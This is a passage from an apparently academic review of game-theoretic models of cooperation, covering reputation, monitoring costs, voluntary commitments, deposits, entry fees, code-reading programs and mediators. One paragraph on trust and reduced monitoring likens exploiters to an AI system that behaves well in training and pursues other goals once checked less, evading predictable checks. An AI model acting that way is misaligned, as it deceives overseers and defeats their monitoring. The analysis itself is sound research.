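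Private signals also weaken the reason to punish. If a player expects the other to cooperate, a bad signal is most likely an error, and the other player probably doesn't know about it. Punishing would only provoke retaliation. But if both players ignore bad signals for this reason, each can defect without being punished.

Players can get around this by telling one another what they saw, provided that they are honest and someone makes the effort to report. Kamei and Nesterov let people report their partner's choices in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When reporting was free, most people did it and they cooperated successfully, but a cost strongly discouraged reporting. Players who rely on other people's reports without making any are second-order free riders.

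### Reputations that go unobserved or fade

When players share reports, they can also withhold cooperation from people they have never met. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) models a very large population in which random pairs play a one-sided donation game, where only the donor can help the recipient. Each player has a good or a bad reputation, and donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones. When the recipient is good, the donor gets a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing.

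Suppose that others observe each act only with probability *q*, and that a donor's reputation stays as it was if nobody observes the act. Let *v* be how much more a player can expect to earn with a good reputation than with a bad one. A good reputation brings *b* the next time the player is a recipient. With probability 1 − *q*, it then survives the player's next act as a donor because nobody observes that act. Hence

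$$v = b + (1-q)v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{b}{q}$$

Helping costs *c* and improves the donor's reputation only if someone observes it. It therefore pays if

$$q\,v = q\cdot\frac{b}{q} = b > c$$

The two *q*s cancel, so the condition for cooperation is the same however rarely anyone observes an act. With *b* = 4 and *q* = 0.1, a donor is one-tenth as likely to be judged for any one act as under full observation, but each judgement lasts ten times as long and is worth 40 instead of 4. The penalty grows automatically, whereas a group that relied on fines would have to raise them tenfold.

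Kim and Murase point out that players have to stay around long enough to feel the effects. They don't calculate how long, but the same reasoning gives a rough idea. If there is a 98 percent chance of another round, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, and each player gives and receives once a round, players benefit from cooperating only if *q* is above about 0.7 percent.

The result changes if reputations fade. Suppose that donors and observers know a recipient's reputation with probability *s*, and otherwise both treat it as "unknown". For everyone to cooperate, donors have to help unknown recipients too. A bad reputation then costs a player *b* only when others know about it, and nothing makes it last longer to compensate, so cooperation requires

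$$s\,b > c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{s}$$

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, people have to know the other person's reputation in more than a quarter of encounters. If they know it in only a tenth, *b* has to be more than ten times *c*. A defector whose later acts go unobserved keeps its bad reputation in the first model but often loses it in the second. A group that can't observe much should therefore keep old judgements until it has new ones, at least if its members stay for a long time.

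Punishment can make up for some of the fading. If donors give up *k* to take *F* from recipients they know to be bad, instead of just refusing to help, the condition becomes *s*(*b* + *F*) > *c*, and *s*(*b* + *F*) must also exceed *k*. With *k* = 0.5 and *F* = 4, cooperation survives if donors know the recipient's reputation in more than an eighth of encounters. Donors lose almost nothing by punishing, because everyone cooperates and they hardly ever have to do it.

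Kim and Murase also compare this with other kinds of error. Their formulas give the following results for *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *F* = 4, where accuracy is the share of cases without the error.

| Problem | Accuracy needed without punishment | Accuracy needed with punishment | Payoff at 20% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody observes the act and the old reputation stays | Any | Not needed | 3 |
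| The recipient's reputation is unknown | 25% | 12.5% | 3, with punishment |
| Observers mistake a defection for cooperation | 25% | 12.5% | 3, with punishment |
| A coin toss decides the new reputation | 25% | 12.5% | 0, with punishment |

In the last three rows, punishment makes cooperation stable at the same levels of accuracy, but it isn't always worth having. At 20 percent accuracy, a coin toss decides reputations so often that 40 percent of players have a bad one. Punishing them uses up everything the rest of the population gains from cooperation, so players earn the same as if they all defected. This fits the experiments with noisy records, where false accusations made regular punishment wasteful. Punishment is much better at making up for missed cheating than for false accusations.

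All these results assume public assessment, meaning everyone agrees on each player's reputation, including whether it is unknown. Without this agreement, observing fewer acts does make cooperation harder. Suppose a donor refuses to help someone it considers bad. An observer who considers the same recipient good will see the refusal as unjustified and think worse of the donor, so one disagreement leads to another. The fewer acts players observe, the more their opinions diverge. Kim and Murase cite earlier work showing that once opinions are completely independent, no norm shared by the whole population can keep cooperation evolutionarily stable.

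### Trusting a partner enough to check less

Checking what a partner did often takes time or money, and a player who already trusts the partner may decide to check less. Perret and colleagues define trust as this reduced monitoring and study whether it can spread. In their model, tit-for-tat players check their partner's action in every round, which lowers their payoff. Trusting players do the same until the partner has cooperated for three rounds. After that, they cooperate and check only occasionally, at random. If a check reveals a defection, they return to tit-for-tat permanently. The model also includes exploiters, who cooperate until their partner trusts them and then always defect.

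In a 50-round game where mutual cooperation pays 1 a round and a check costs 0.25, two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each. The table shows the results for trusting players when defecting against a cooperator pays 2, the largest temptation in the study. These figures follow from the payoff formulas of Perret and colleagues.

| Chance of a check once trust exists | Checks among trusting players | Rounds an exploiter gets away with | Earnings of a trusting player with another | Earnings of an exploiter with a trusting player |
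| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 15 | 4 | 46 | 10 |
| 4% | 5 | 21 | 49 | 45 |
| 2% | 4 | 31 | 49 | 64 |

Reducing the chance of a check from 100 to 25 percent avoids many checks, and exploitation is still not worthwhile. But exploitation becomes worthwhile if the chance drops from 4 to 2 percent, which avoids only about one check in the whole game.

In their simulations of 100 players, trusting cooperators were the most common type in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the cost of checking was moderate. Adding both trusting players and exploiters raised overall cooperation at every cost tested, although defectors were the most common type when the cost was very high. Trust made less difference in coordination games, such as the choice between reserving compute and working alone. In these games, players who always cooperate can do well without checking anyone.

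Trust helped more in coordination games when players sometimes defected by mistake, because a trusting player overlooks mistakes in rounds it doesn't check. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benefit was largest when 2 or 3 percent of moves were mistakes. Some of this advantage may come from forgiveness rather than less checking. The only alternative that responds to a partner's behaviour is tit-for-tat, which never overlooks a mistake, and the model has no player that checks every round but forgives an occasional defection.

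Perret and colleagues compare their exploiters to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once developers monitor it less. In the model, exploiters don't know which rounds their partner will check, and checks are always accurate. An exploiter that could predict the checks would cooperate in the checked rounds and defect in the rest, so occasional checks would never expose it.

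## How a voluntary commitment sustains cooperation

Fines, withdrawn cooperation and bad reputations all depend on someone finding out what an agent did. A voluntary commitment depends on this less, because some would-be defectors reveal themselves before anything is at stake. Han and colleagues' 2013 model shows how such a commitment can sustain cooperation between two agents that meet only once and know nothing about each other's past.

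Before they play a donation game, one agent may propose that both cooperate:

1. The proposer asks the other agent to commit to cooperating.
2. If the other agent refuses, they don't play and both get 0.
3. If it accepts, the proposer pays the arrangement cost ε, and both agents then choose whether to cooperate.
4. An agent that accepted and then defects pays the proposer compensation δ.

When two proposers meet, only one of them pays ε, so each pays ε/2 on average. The model has five strategies:

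- Proposers offer a commitment, cooperate if the other agent accepts and otherwise refuse to play.
- Unconditional cooperators accept any offer and always cooperate, but never make an offer themselves.
- Defectors refuse every offer, and defect if they play without one.
- Fake committers accept and then defect.
- Commitment free riders accept and cooperate if someone makes them an offer, and otherwise defect.

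With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and ε = 0.25, the agent named in each row earns the following on average.

| | With a proposer | With an unconditional cooperator | With a defector | With a fake committer | With a commitment free rider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer | 2.875 | 2.75 | 0 | δ − 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Defector | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
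| Fake committer | 4 − δ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commitment free rider | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom three rows differ only in the first column. When there are no proposers around, all three strategies simply defect.

### How high ε and δ can or must be

Han and colleagues compare proposers with each of these three strategies in turn, using the half-and-half test for risk dominance.

Defectors are the easiest to deal with. A proposer earns 2.875 with another proposer and nothing with a defector, while a defector earns nothing with either. Proposers therefore earn more than defectors unless ε exceeds 2(*b* − *c*), which is 6 here. This requires no monitor, because the proposer hears the refusal directly. No game follows the refusal, so the defector cannot exploit anyone.

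Commitment free riders keep every promise they make, so better monitoring wouldn't help against them either. They earn the full 3 with a proposer, who gets only 2.75. Their weakness is that two of them never reach an agreement, so both defect. Proposers are risk-dominant if

$$\left(b-c-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)+(b-c-\varepsilon) > (b-c)+0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon < \tfrac{2}{3}(b-c)$$

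With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, ε has to be below 2.

Only fake committers make monitoring necessary. The condition is

$$\left(b-c-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)+(\delta-c-\varepsilon) > (b-\delta)+0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta > c+\tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon$$

At ε = 0.25, δ has to exceed 1.1875. If the proposer can collect only some of the time, the average amount it collects has to exceed this. That figure is midway between 1.125, above which a lone fake committer does worse than the proposers around it, and 1.25, above which a lone proposer does better than the fake committers around it. Han and colleagues found that once δ is well above this range, raising it further makes almost no difference to how common proposers are.

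### How much cooperation to expect

Proposers never take over permanently. Unconditional cooperators can slowly replace them, because they get the benefit of every agreement without losing ε. These cooperators have no protection against defectors, so one of the three defecting strategies soon replaces them. Proposers can then spread again, because they cooperate with one another and lose nothing when a defector refuses an agreement.

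How long each stage lasts determines the amount of cooperation. For a population of 100 with β = 0.1 and δ = 4, the payoffs above and the standard formulas for fixation give these shares of time:

| Arrangement cost ε | Proposers | Unconditional cooperators | Commitment free riders | Defectors and fake committers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 80% | 5% | 3% | 12% |
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 7% | 27% |
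| 2 | 22% | 8% | 37% | 34% |

Cooperation falls well before ε reaches its limit of 2, so the limit is a poor guide to how large ε can safely be. At ε = 1, proposers still easily pass the test against all three defecting strategies, but unconditional cooperators replace proposers nearly three times as fast as at ε = 0.25.

These figures depend on new strategies being rare. In a very large population under the replicator dynamics, proposers and commitment free riders would coexist instead. At ε = 0.25, they earn the same when about 96 percent are proposers and 4 percent are free riders. The free riders also help, because they exploit unconditional cooperators and so stop them from spreading. Defectors and fake committers can't spread either. At ε = 2, however, proposers and free riders each make up half the population, and a quarter of all meetings are between two free riders who both defect.

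The model also assumes that a proposer loses nothing if the other agent refuses its offer. *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2012) uses an earlier version that has no commitment free riders and in which the proposer loses ε even when refused. A lone proposer among defectors then loses ε in every meeting instead of breaking even, and the limit on ε against defectors drops from 2(*b* − *c*) to 2(*b* − *c*)/3. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1, δ = 4 and an ε of only 0.05, proposers made up the population 77 percent of the time and defectors 19 percent. A way of asking that takes few resources, such as an automated message, matters most where few other agents are likely to agree.

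### Sharing the arrangement cost

A proposer can also demand that the other side pay half of ε, and walk away if it won't. Commitment free riders then have to pay like everyone else or go without an agreement. Han and colleagues show that the conditions become

$$\varepsilon < 2(b-c), \qquad \delta > c+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

In the running example, the limit on ε rises from 2 to 6. Two cooperators together gain 6, from which ε is subtracted once, so the new limit only requires their joint gain to exceed ε. An agreement can meet this requirement and still bring very little benefit. At ε = 5, each side keeps 0.5 of the 3 it gains from cooperating. At ε = 0.25, the smallest sufficient compensation falls slightly, from 1.1875 to 1.0625.

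Proposers who insist on sharing the cost lose some partners who would have cooperated. At ε = 0.25, a proposer who pays the whole cost gets 2.75 from an unconditional cooperator who won't share it, while a proposer who insists on sharing gets nothing. Han and colleagues found that paying the whole cost does slightly better when ε is close to zero. They suspect it would also do better if agents gained a reputation for generosity, but the model doesn't include reputations.

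### Agreements in groups

An agreement between two players fails if either refuses, but if four members of a group of five agree, they have to decide whether to go ahead without the fifth. In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts give each proposer a minimum, *M*. The proposer contributes if at least *M* members, including itself, commit. Otherwise it refuses to play, and everyone gets 0. Proposers in the same group split the cost of arranging the commitment, ε.

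The earlier public goods game with five agents and a multiplier of 3 shows why the minimum matters. For groups, the risk-dominance test compares each strategy's total payoff across all possible mixes of the two strategies. If *M* = 3, a proposer's payoffs in groups with three, four and five proposers add up to 0.8 + 1.4 + 2 = 4.2, minus its share of ε each time. A defector's payoffs in groups with three and four proposers add up to 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2. Proposers therefore fail the test if arranging the commitment has any cost. The results for the other minimums follow.

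| Minimum number of committed members | Limit on ε against defectors |
| --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | None works |
| 4 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 10 |

In general, the minimum plus the multiplier has to exceed the group size by more than 1, so a smaller multiplier requires more members to commit.

Commitment free riders impose a tighter limit that doesn't depend on the minimum, since they always accept. For a group of *n* with multiplier *r*, the condition is

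$$\varepsilon < \frac{(r-1)c}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n}$$

which is about 0.88 in the example. The long sum in the denominator is there because a lone proposer pays all of ε, two pay half each, and so on.

Against fake committers, δ has to exceed 0.19 + 0.22ε, or about 0.25 when ε is 0.25. This threshold seems too low to rely on. A lone fake committer in a group of proposers earns 2.4 − δ, while proposers in a group without one earn 1.95, so the fake committer does better unless δ is above 0.45. The formula's threshold is lower because it also includes groups with one proposer and four fake committers, in which the proposer collects compensation from all four. That compensation helps proposers spread when they are rare but doesn't stop a few fake committers from joining them later.

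Han and colleagues calculated how often each strategy would prevail in a population of 100, with groups of five, a multiplier of 4, ε = 0.25 and δ = 2. Proposers, counting all their different minimums together, prevailed about two-thirds of the time, and unconditional contributors and defectors 16 percent of the time each. Fake committers and commitment free riders almost disappeared. With a multiplier of 3 and the same ε, the best rule was to go ahead if at least three others agreed. Requiring all five to commit would keep defectors out completely, but a single refusal would then deny the other four any gains from cooperating.

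*Emergence of Cooperation in Group Interactions*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, points out that refusing to play deprives willing members of the benefits as well as free riders. The alternative is to play anyway and restrict non-members' access to the benefits, at some expense. As the group model paper describes that work, restriction led to higher contributions than refusal, particularly in larger groups or when the benefits were larger. An API owner who can withdraw keys has this option, but agents that only share the API may not.

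Agreements can also cover several rounds, and proposers then need a rule for what to do when some members break their promise. Han and colleagues conclude that proposers can carry on with fewer contributors if the agreement lasts for fewer than about 10 rounds, but should be as strict as at the start if it lasts for more than 40. These numbers deserve some caution because the published payoff formula for carrying on still includes compensation, which proposers are supposed to waive in that case.

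### Letting a central organiser ask

In *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions*, Han, Pereira and colleagues model a group in which a central authority, rather than a player, asks every member to commit. If enough members accept, they split the arrangement cost ε equally, and any of them that then defects pays a fine δ to the authority instead of compensating the others. If too few accept, the group plays without an agreement.

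Every member must now help pay for the agreement. With a multiplier of 3, five players and a minimum of four, the limit on ε rises from 0.88 to 2.22. The fine must exceed 0.4, the amount an agent gains by free riding in this game. The arrangement cost does not affect this condition because honest members and fake committers pay the same share.

At ε = 0.5 and δ = 4, agents that accepted and kept their promise prevailed 97 percent of the time when a central authority arranged the agreement, whereas individual proposers prevailed 42 percent of the time. Han and colleagues assume that an authority can arrange the agreement for the same ε as an individual. The result probably doesn't depend on this assumption, since cooperation survives a much higher ε when an authority arranges the agreement.

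The choice of strategies matters more. The central version leaves out agents that accept and then cooperate whether or not an agreement forms. As long as everyone commits, these agents earn as much as those that would defect without an agreement, so they can spread by chance. Defectors can easily exploit a population of them, because they keep contributing even after defectors have prevented an agreement. The 97 percent would probably be lower if the model included them.

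*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) does include them, in a two-player game where an institution charges both players for the agreement. Without mistakes, no strategy is evolutionarily stable, for the reason just given. It helps if agents occasionally make mistakes about whether to join, because these mistakes sometimes leave a pair without an agreement, and agents that cooperate anyway then earn less than those that don't.

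The institution in this model can spend a fixed budget per agent on rewarding members who keep the agreement or on punishing those who break it. Under the half-and-half test, either approach deters fake committers once the amount per agent exceeds *c*, but with a sufficient budget, rewards produced more cooperation. The payoffs suggest that this is because a reward for keeping an agreement also gives agents a reason to join one, whereas a fine gives an agent unwilling to pay ε no reason to join. Cooperation also rose under both schemes when the institution set aside part of the budget for anyone willing to join.

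### When agents can leave after committing

Agents may also be free to leave after making an agreement. In Song and Han's (2025) *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players first decide whether to commit, then choose to cooperate, defect or leave. If either leaves, both get a fixed payoff that is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Song and Han set *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, so two cooperators earn 1 each before paying for the commitment.

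The option to leave made agents slightly more willing to commit. But cooperation fell to nearly zero as soon as commitment had any cost, and agents left more often as the payoff for leaving rose. In this version, an agent that breaks its promise owes no compensation, so the commitment gives it no reason to cooperate. The result therefore applies to unenforced promises and isn't evidence against agreements backed by the compensation δ.

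Song and Han then added rewards. Under a strict rule, only committed players who cooperated received one. When players who left received 0.1, a reward above about 0.75 was enough for widespread cooperation, even if committing greatly reduced a player's payoff. Under a flexible rule, committed players who left also received the reward. Some players then committed, left and collected the reward without cooperating, and more did so as the payoff for leaving rose.

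The strict rule led to more cooperation, but the flexible rule could leave the population better off when players gained a lot by leaving and rewards were 0.5 or less. In this model, each committed player loses the full ε, so if ε is above 1, two players who commit and cooperate end up with less than two who defect without an agreement. If rewards are large enough, cooperation can still be the most common behaviour in that case, even though everyone would be better off without the agreements.

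## Deposits, entry costs and binding delegation

Compensation for a broken promise is hard to collect from an agent that refuses to pay or has nothing left. An agent can instead back its promise by paying a deposit, paying to join the group, or giving up control of its own action. These methods differ in how much the group still has to observe afterwards. A deposit, like a fine, deters an act of cheating only if the group is likely enough to detect that act. With an entry cost, the group only has to catch a cheater once during a long membership. If an agent has handed its action to a program it can't override, someone has to check the program instead of watching the action.

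### Deposits

An agent pays a deposit before the interaction and gets it back if it follows the rules. In the five-agent public goods game, free riding gains an agent 0.4 a round. If the group catches a free rider with probability *q* and then keeps its deposit *D*, free riding is unprofitable when *qD* > 0.4. At *q* = 0.25, the deposit has to exceed 1.6. The threshold is the same for a fine, and false alarms raise both in the same way.

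A deposit differs in how the money is collected. The group already holds it, so an agent that cheats can't avoid losing the money by emptying its account, and nobody has to give up *k* to punish it. However, every agent, including the honest ones, needs the money up front.

These figures assume that an agent makes a new deposit after losing one. Suppose instead that one deposit covers 50 rounds, and an agent that loses it stays in the group. An agent that free rides throughout gains 20 and loses the deposit only once, so the deposit would have to be about 20.

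Sasaki, Okada and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment to Cooperation and Peer Punishment*, combine deposits with peer punishment. Their model has a very large population and three stages:

1. Each player may place a deposit with a neutral institution.
2. Random pairs play the donation game.
3. Each player meets another random player and may pay to punish it, either for defecting or for not making a deposit.

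Players who make a deposit get it back if they cooperate and punish as the rules require. The rules include punishment because players who make no deposit have none to lose if they defect.

Sasaki and colleagues compare these committed players with pool punishers, who fund an institution whether or not there is anyone to punish. Once everybody complies, only pool punishers keep paying, so committed players replace them. In one example with cooperators, defectors, pool punishers and committed players, about 65 percent of starting populations ended with everyone committed and the rest with everyone defecting. Fake committers can't spread among committed players if the deposit is larger than what they gain by defecting. The rules can also forbid antisocial punishment, so that a committed player who punishes cooperators loses its deposit.

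The weak point is the duty to punish. When everyone has made a deposit and cooperates, nobody can tell who would punish a defector. Players who wouldn't are second-order free riders, and they earn as much as the others, so they can become common by chance. Sasaki and colleagues suggest making players prove that they are willing to punish, but don't model this. They also assume that everyone knows what everyone else did. Their model shows how deposits can reduce the burden of enforcement, but not how well deposits work under partial monitoring.

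### When everyone knows which round is the last

The threat of withdrawing cooperation deters cheating only if there are later rounds in which to withdraw it. In the last of a fixed number of rounds, neither player can be punished later, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) shows that deposits can stop this. After each round, every player decides whether to place a sum with a neutral intermediary. At the end of the game, the intermediary returns the money to everyone except the first player who cheated or skipped a deposit. Once someone has done either, all players defect and stop making deposits for the rest of the game.

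For example, in a two-round donation game with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, both players cooperate in the first round, earn 3 and deposit 1. A player who defects in the second round gains 1 but loses the deposit, so they gain nothing overall. A player who defects in the first round earns 4 and then 0, compared with 6 for cooperating twice. A player who cooperates in the first round but skips the deposit earns even less, 3 and then 0. If the players value money 2 percent less when it comes a round later, the deposit costs each of them only 0.02.

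In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the amount at stake must at least equal what a player could gain by defecting in the last round, however long the game is. Deposits earn no interest, so players do best to make them as late as possible. Salizzoni and colleagues also calculated how long the game has to be if nobody can deposit more in a round than they earned in it. For most of the payoffs they took from earlier studies, two or three rounds were enough.

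All this assumes that everyone sees every action. Salizzoni and colleagues leave noisy monitoring to future work, but the two-round example suggests what would change. At *q* = 0.25, the deposit would have to be at least 4, which is again the gain from cheating divided by *q*. The players would also have to make it before the first round rather than after it, because a player who defects in that round gains 1 and has only a one-in-four chance of losing the 3 it would earn in the second, an average loss of 0.75. Each false alarm would take an honest player's deposit and end cooperation for everyone.

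In larger groups, the others don't all have to stop contributing when someone cheats. If everyone can see who cheated, three of the other four agents in the public goods game could keep contributing, bound by deposits of their own. The cheater would then earn 1.8 in each later round, less than the 2 it would have earned by cooperating. If all four kept contributing, it would earn 2.4 in every round, and could start cheating before it had deposited anything. Salizzoni and colleagues find in their own eight-player example that the deposits have to be larger the more players keep contributing.

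Salizzoni and colleagues also apply deposits to a common-pool resource that becomes more expensive to harvest as it shrinks. Users make a deposit in every round in which they all harvest with restraint. After a violation, everyone harvests without regard for the future, and the violator loses its deposits. This works because a user can gain only a limited amount from one excessive harvest, so in a long enough game the deposits add up to more than that gain. They sketch this argument without proving it in full.

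The necessary deposit depends heavily on the withdrawal limit. Suppose five users share a stock of 20 and normally harvest 2 each. If a user can at most double its harvest, it gains 2 by doing so in the last round, and a deposit of 2 is enough under perfect monitoring. If it can take all 12 units that the others leave, it gains 10. At *q* = 0.25, the necessary deposits are 8 and 40. Capping withdrawals at double the normal harvest would thus reduce the deposit from 40 to 8, while perfect monitoring without a cap would only reduce it to 10.

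The intermediary has to see what the players did, follow the refund rule and stay solvent. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money automatically, and mention AI agents as possible users. It could keep the money safe, but someone would still have to report who cheated.

### Entry costs

Instead of holding a deposit, a group can charge new members a fee that it never returns, and expel any free rider it catches. Suppose the five-agent group plays 50 rounds. A cooperator earns 2 a round, or 100 in total. A single cheat among cooperators earns 2.4 a round until the group expels it, which gives it an expected total of

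$$2.4\times\frac{1-(1-q)^{50}}{q}$$

At *q* = 0.1, the cheat lasts about 10 rounds on average and earns about 24. An entry cost between 24 and 100 therefore keeps cheats out and still leaves cooperators better off for joining.

| Detection probability *q* per round | Smallest entry cost that keeps cheats out | What a cooperator has left after paying it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 9.6 | 90.4 |
| 10% | 23.9 | 76.1 |
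| 5% | 44.3 | 55.7 |
| 2% | 76.3 | 23.7 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5% | 106.4 | Less than nothing |

An entry cost can work even with fairly poor monitoring, because the group has up to 50 chances to catch the same agent. But cooperators lose more and more of their earnings as *q* falls. When *q* is below about 0.8 percent, no entry cost works, because a cheat then expects to earn more than 100 and would pay more to join than a cooperator would.

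The calculation assumes that outsiders earn nothing and that there are no false alarms. If outsiders could earn 1 a round elsewhere, the workable range at *q* = 0.1 would shrink from 24–100 to about 14–50. False alarms narrow the range more. If the group wrongly expels each cooperator with a probability of 5 percent a round and replaces those it expels, a cooperator lasts about 18 rounds and earns 37, so the entry cost has to be between 24 and 37.

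The threat of expulsion is enough to deter an agent that can freely choose between cheating and cooperating for all 50 rounds, since cooperating earns 100 and cheating earns 24. The entry cost is for agents that would cheat regardless, or that can return under a new name, which may be easy for software. If an expelled agent can return immediately by paying again, the entry cost works like a fine, and it must exceed 0.4/*q* (4 at *q* = 0.1) to make cooperation the better choice.

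Entry costs also don't deter cheating near the end of the game. At *q* = 0.1, a member gains by cheating in the last two rounds, when it has little left to lose from expulsion. A deposit refunded to honest members could prevent this.

In some theories, entry costs also signal commitment, because only those who intend to cooperate gain enough from joining to justify the cost. This requires cheats to gain less from joining than cooperators do, which is true in the example only because the group expels cheats. Without expulsion, a cheat would earn 120 over 50 rounds, more than a cooperator would, so a high entry cost would drive away cooperators first.

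Experiments with people suggest that expensive signals aren't especially reliable. *Intuitive and deliberative processes underlying commitment signaling for cooperative assortment* (Lang, Ružičková and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which 2,223 participants played a public goods game and could pay to signal their commitment. Some had to decide quickly and others had to wait first. Under time pressure, only expensive signals separated cooperators from selfish players, and even those did not consistently predict later cooperation. When people had time to think, cooperators chose the cheap signal more often than selfish players did, and also contributed more. Raising a group's entry cost may therefore fail to attract more committed members.

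### Programs that read each other's code

In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) point out that acting unselfishly lowers an individual's payoff, but being committed to doing so can raise it, because others then behave differently. They argue that moral feelings may have evolved in humans for this reason. Commitment can only evolve this way if others know who is committed. Humans have to judge this from behaviour and reputation, whereas a program can show its code.

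In a program equilibrium, players choose programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) credits Tennenholtz with introducing the idea in 2004. A simple program for the donation game cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they earn 3 each. If one player instead submits a program that defects, that player earns 0, because the other program detects the difference and defects too. Cooperation is therefore stable even if the players meet only once and nobody checks what they did.

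Requiring an exact copy is impractical, since two programs that behave identically may differ in a variable name. A program could instead simulate the other one and copy its move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever unless each sometimes cooperates without running a simulation. If each does so 10 percent of the time, two copies always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating. Against such a program, one that always defects gets 4 in a tenth of its encounters and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.4 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

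This removes the need to detect cheating afterwards, but players have to know that the code they read is the code that will run. As Schlegel and Sun note, a player might show only part of its program or change it after the inspection. Suppose a check before the game catches a swapped program with probability *v*, and the other player then refuses to play. A player who swaps in a program that defects earns 4(1 − *v*) on average, while an honest one earns 3, so swapping earns less than honesty once *v* exceeds 25 percent. In a longer game, one successful check could cover every round, provided nobody can change the program later.

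One way to perform this check is remote attestation. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program even from the machine's owner. Its hardware can produce cryptographic proof of which code is running, and the other side can compare this with the code it inspected. Schlegel and Sun cite work showing that running language models this way slows them by at most about 7 percent on recent Nvidia chips. They also mention attacks that extract secrets from these environments, for example by measuring how long operations take.

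Even perfect attestation only proves which program is running. If that program is a language model, the other agents still don't know whether it will cooperate. A small program that controls the model's access to the shared resource would be easier to trust. For example, it could reject any call beyond the agent's share of the budget.

### Mediators

Players can also delegate their actions to a mediator, a third party that announces in advance how it will act for those who use it. In the donation game, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it brings 3 instead of 0 if the other player also delegates. The mediator sees directly who has delegated, so it doesn't have to find out afterwards what anyone did.

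In the five-agent group, a mediator needs a minimum number of members, as a group agreement does. If the mediator contributes only when all five delegate, nobody gains by staying out, but cooperation stops for everyone if one agent fails to delegate, perhaps because of a fault. If four are enough, one agent can choose to stay out and earn 2.4, while the other four get 1.4 each. None of the four has a reason to leave, because it would then get nothing.

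A mediator helps only if it controls the agents' actions. An agent with two keys to the shared service can delegate one and use the other to exceed its share, so the group must again detect cheating. The mediator may also have its own interests. Schlegel and Sun cite research on auctions in which the auctioneer exploits what bidders reveal, which makes many standard designs unworkable unless the auctioneer makes some further commitment.

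Binding commitments do not always help the group. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that commitments that harm the common good can also evolve. For example, one of the five users of the shared stock might visibly bind itself to taking a fifth of the stock each round. If the others care enough about the future, their best response is to keep taking only a tenth each, because a second user taking a fifth would eventually destroy the stock. The bound user then gains at the others' expense.

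### Public promises and reputation

Agents may have no intermediary to hold deposits and no way to verify code. In *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025), reputation alone backs a promise. Two players in a donation game each decide whether they are willing to commit to cooperating. If both are willing, they announce a joint commitment and each pays an arrangement cost; otherwise, there is no commitment.

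Under the most successful strategy, players commit only with partners they consider good, cooperate if there is a commitment and otherwise defect. Observers judge players only on what they do after making a commitment, rating those who keep it as good and those who break it as bad.

When opinions are private, observers' disagreements about one player can spread to the players who deal with it, which undermines ordinary reputation systems. Voluntary commitment avoids this because a player who distrusts a partner declines to commit, and defecting then doesn't count against that player.

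Suppose each observer mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse, 5 percent of the time. About 95 percent of observers then think well of an honest player, meaning one that keeps its commitments, and about 5 percent think well of a fake committer. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and an arrangement cost of 1 for each player, two honest players commit in 90 percent of their meetings and earn 1.8 on average. A fake committer earns only about 0.15 from meetings with honest players, because they rarely agree to commit with it.

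Krellner and Han simulated populations of 100 players with nine strategies, starting with nobody cooperating. With an error rate of 1 percent, players cooperated more than 70 percent of the time in nearly all cases where the benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and committing. Without errors, they cooperated close to 90 percent of the time.

Surprisingly, cooperation became less common when the benefit was very large compared with the arrangement cost, especially at an error rate of 5 percent. Careful players sometimes distrust an honest partner by mistake, and they lose more by doing so when cooperation is worth more. As a result, players who commit with anyone earn more than careful players and become common, which allows fake committers to exploit them.

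These promises need more observation than any of the other arrangements. Everyone has to know, without error, which players have made a commitment, and in the model everyone also observes what those players do, with each observer making errors independently. With 50 observers and an error rate of 5 percent, all of them will almost never mistake the same act of cooperation for a defection. If they all relied on one log with the same error rate, they would all make that mistake 5 percent of the time. The honest player could then recover its reputation only if someone was willing to commit with a partner they considered bad.

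## Punishment and commitment compared in the same model

Punishment and commitment are easiest to compare in the same game against the same rivals. In their 2013 study, Han and colleagues replaced the proposers in their donation game with punishers, who cooperate with everyone and give up *k* of their own payoff to take *F* from the payoff of anyone who defects. The rivals were again unconditional cooperators, defectors, fake committers and commitment free riders. Because punishers never propose commitments, fake committers and commitment free riders defect against them, just as defectors do.

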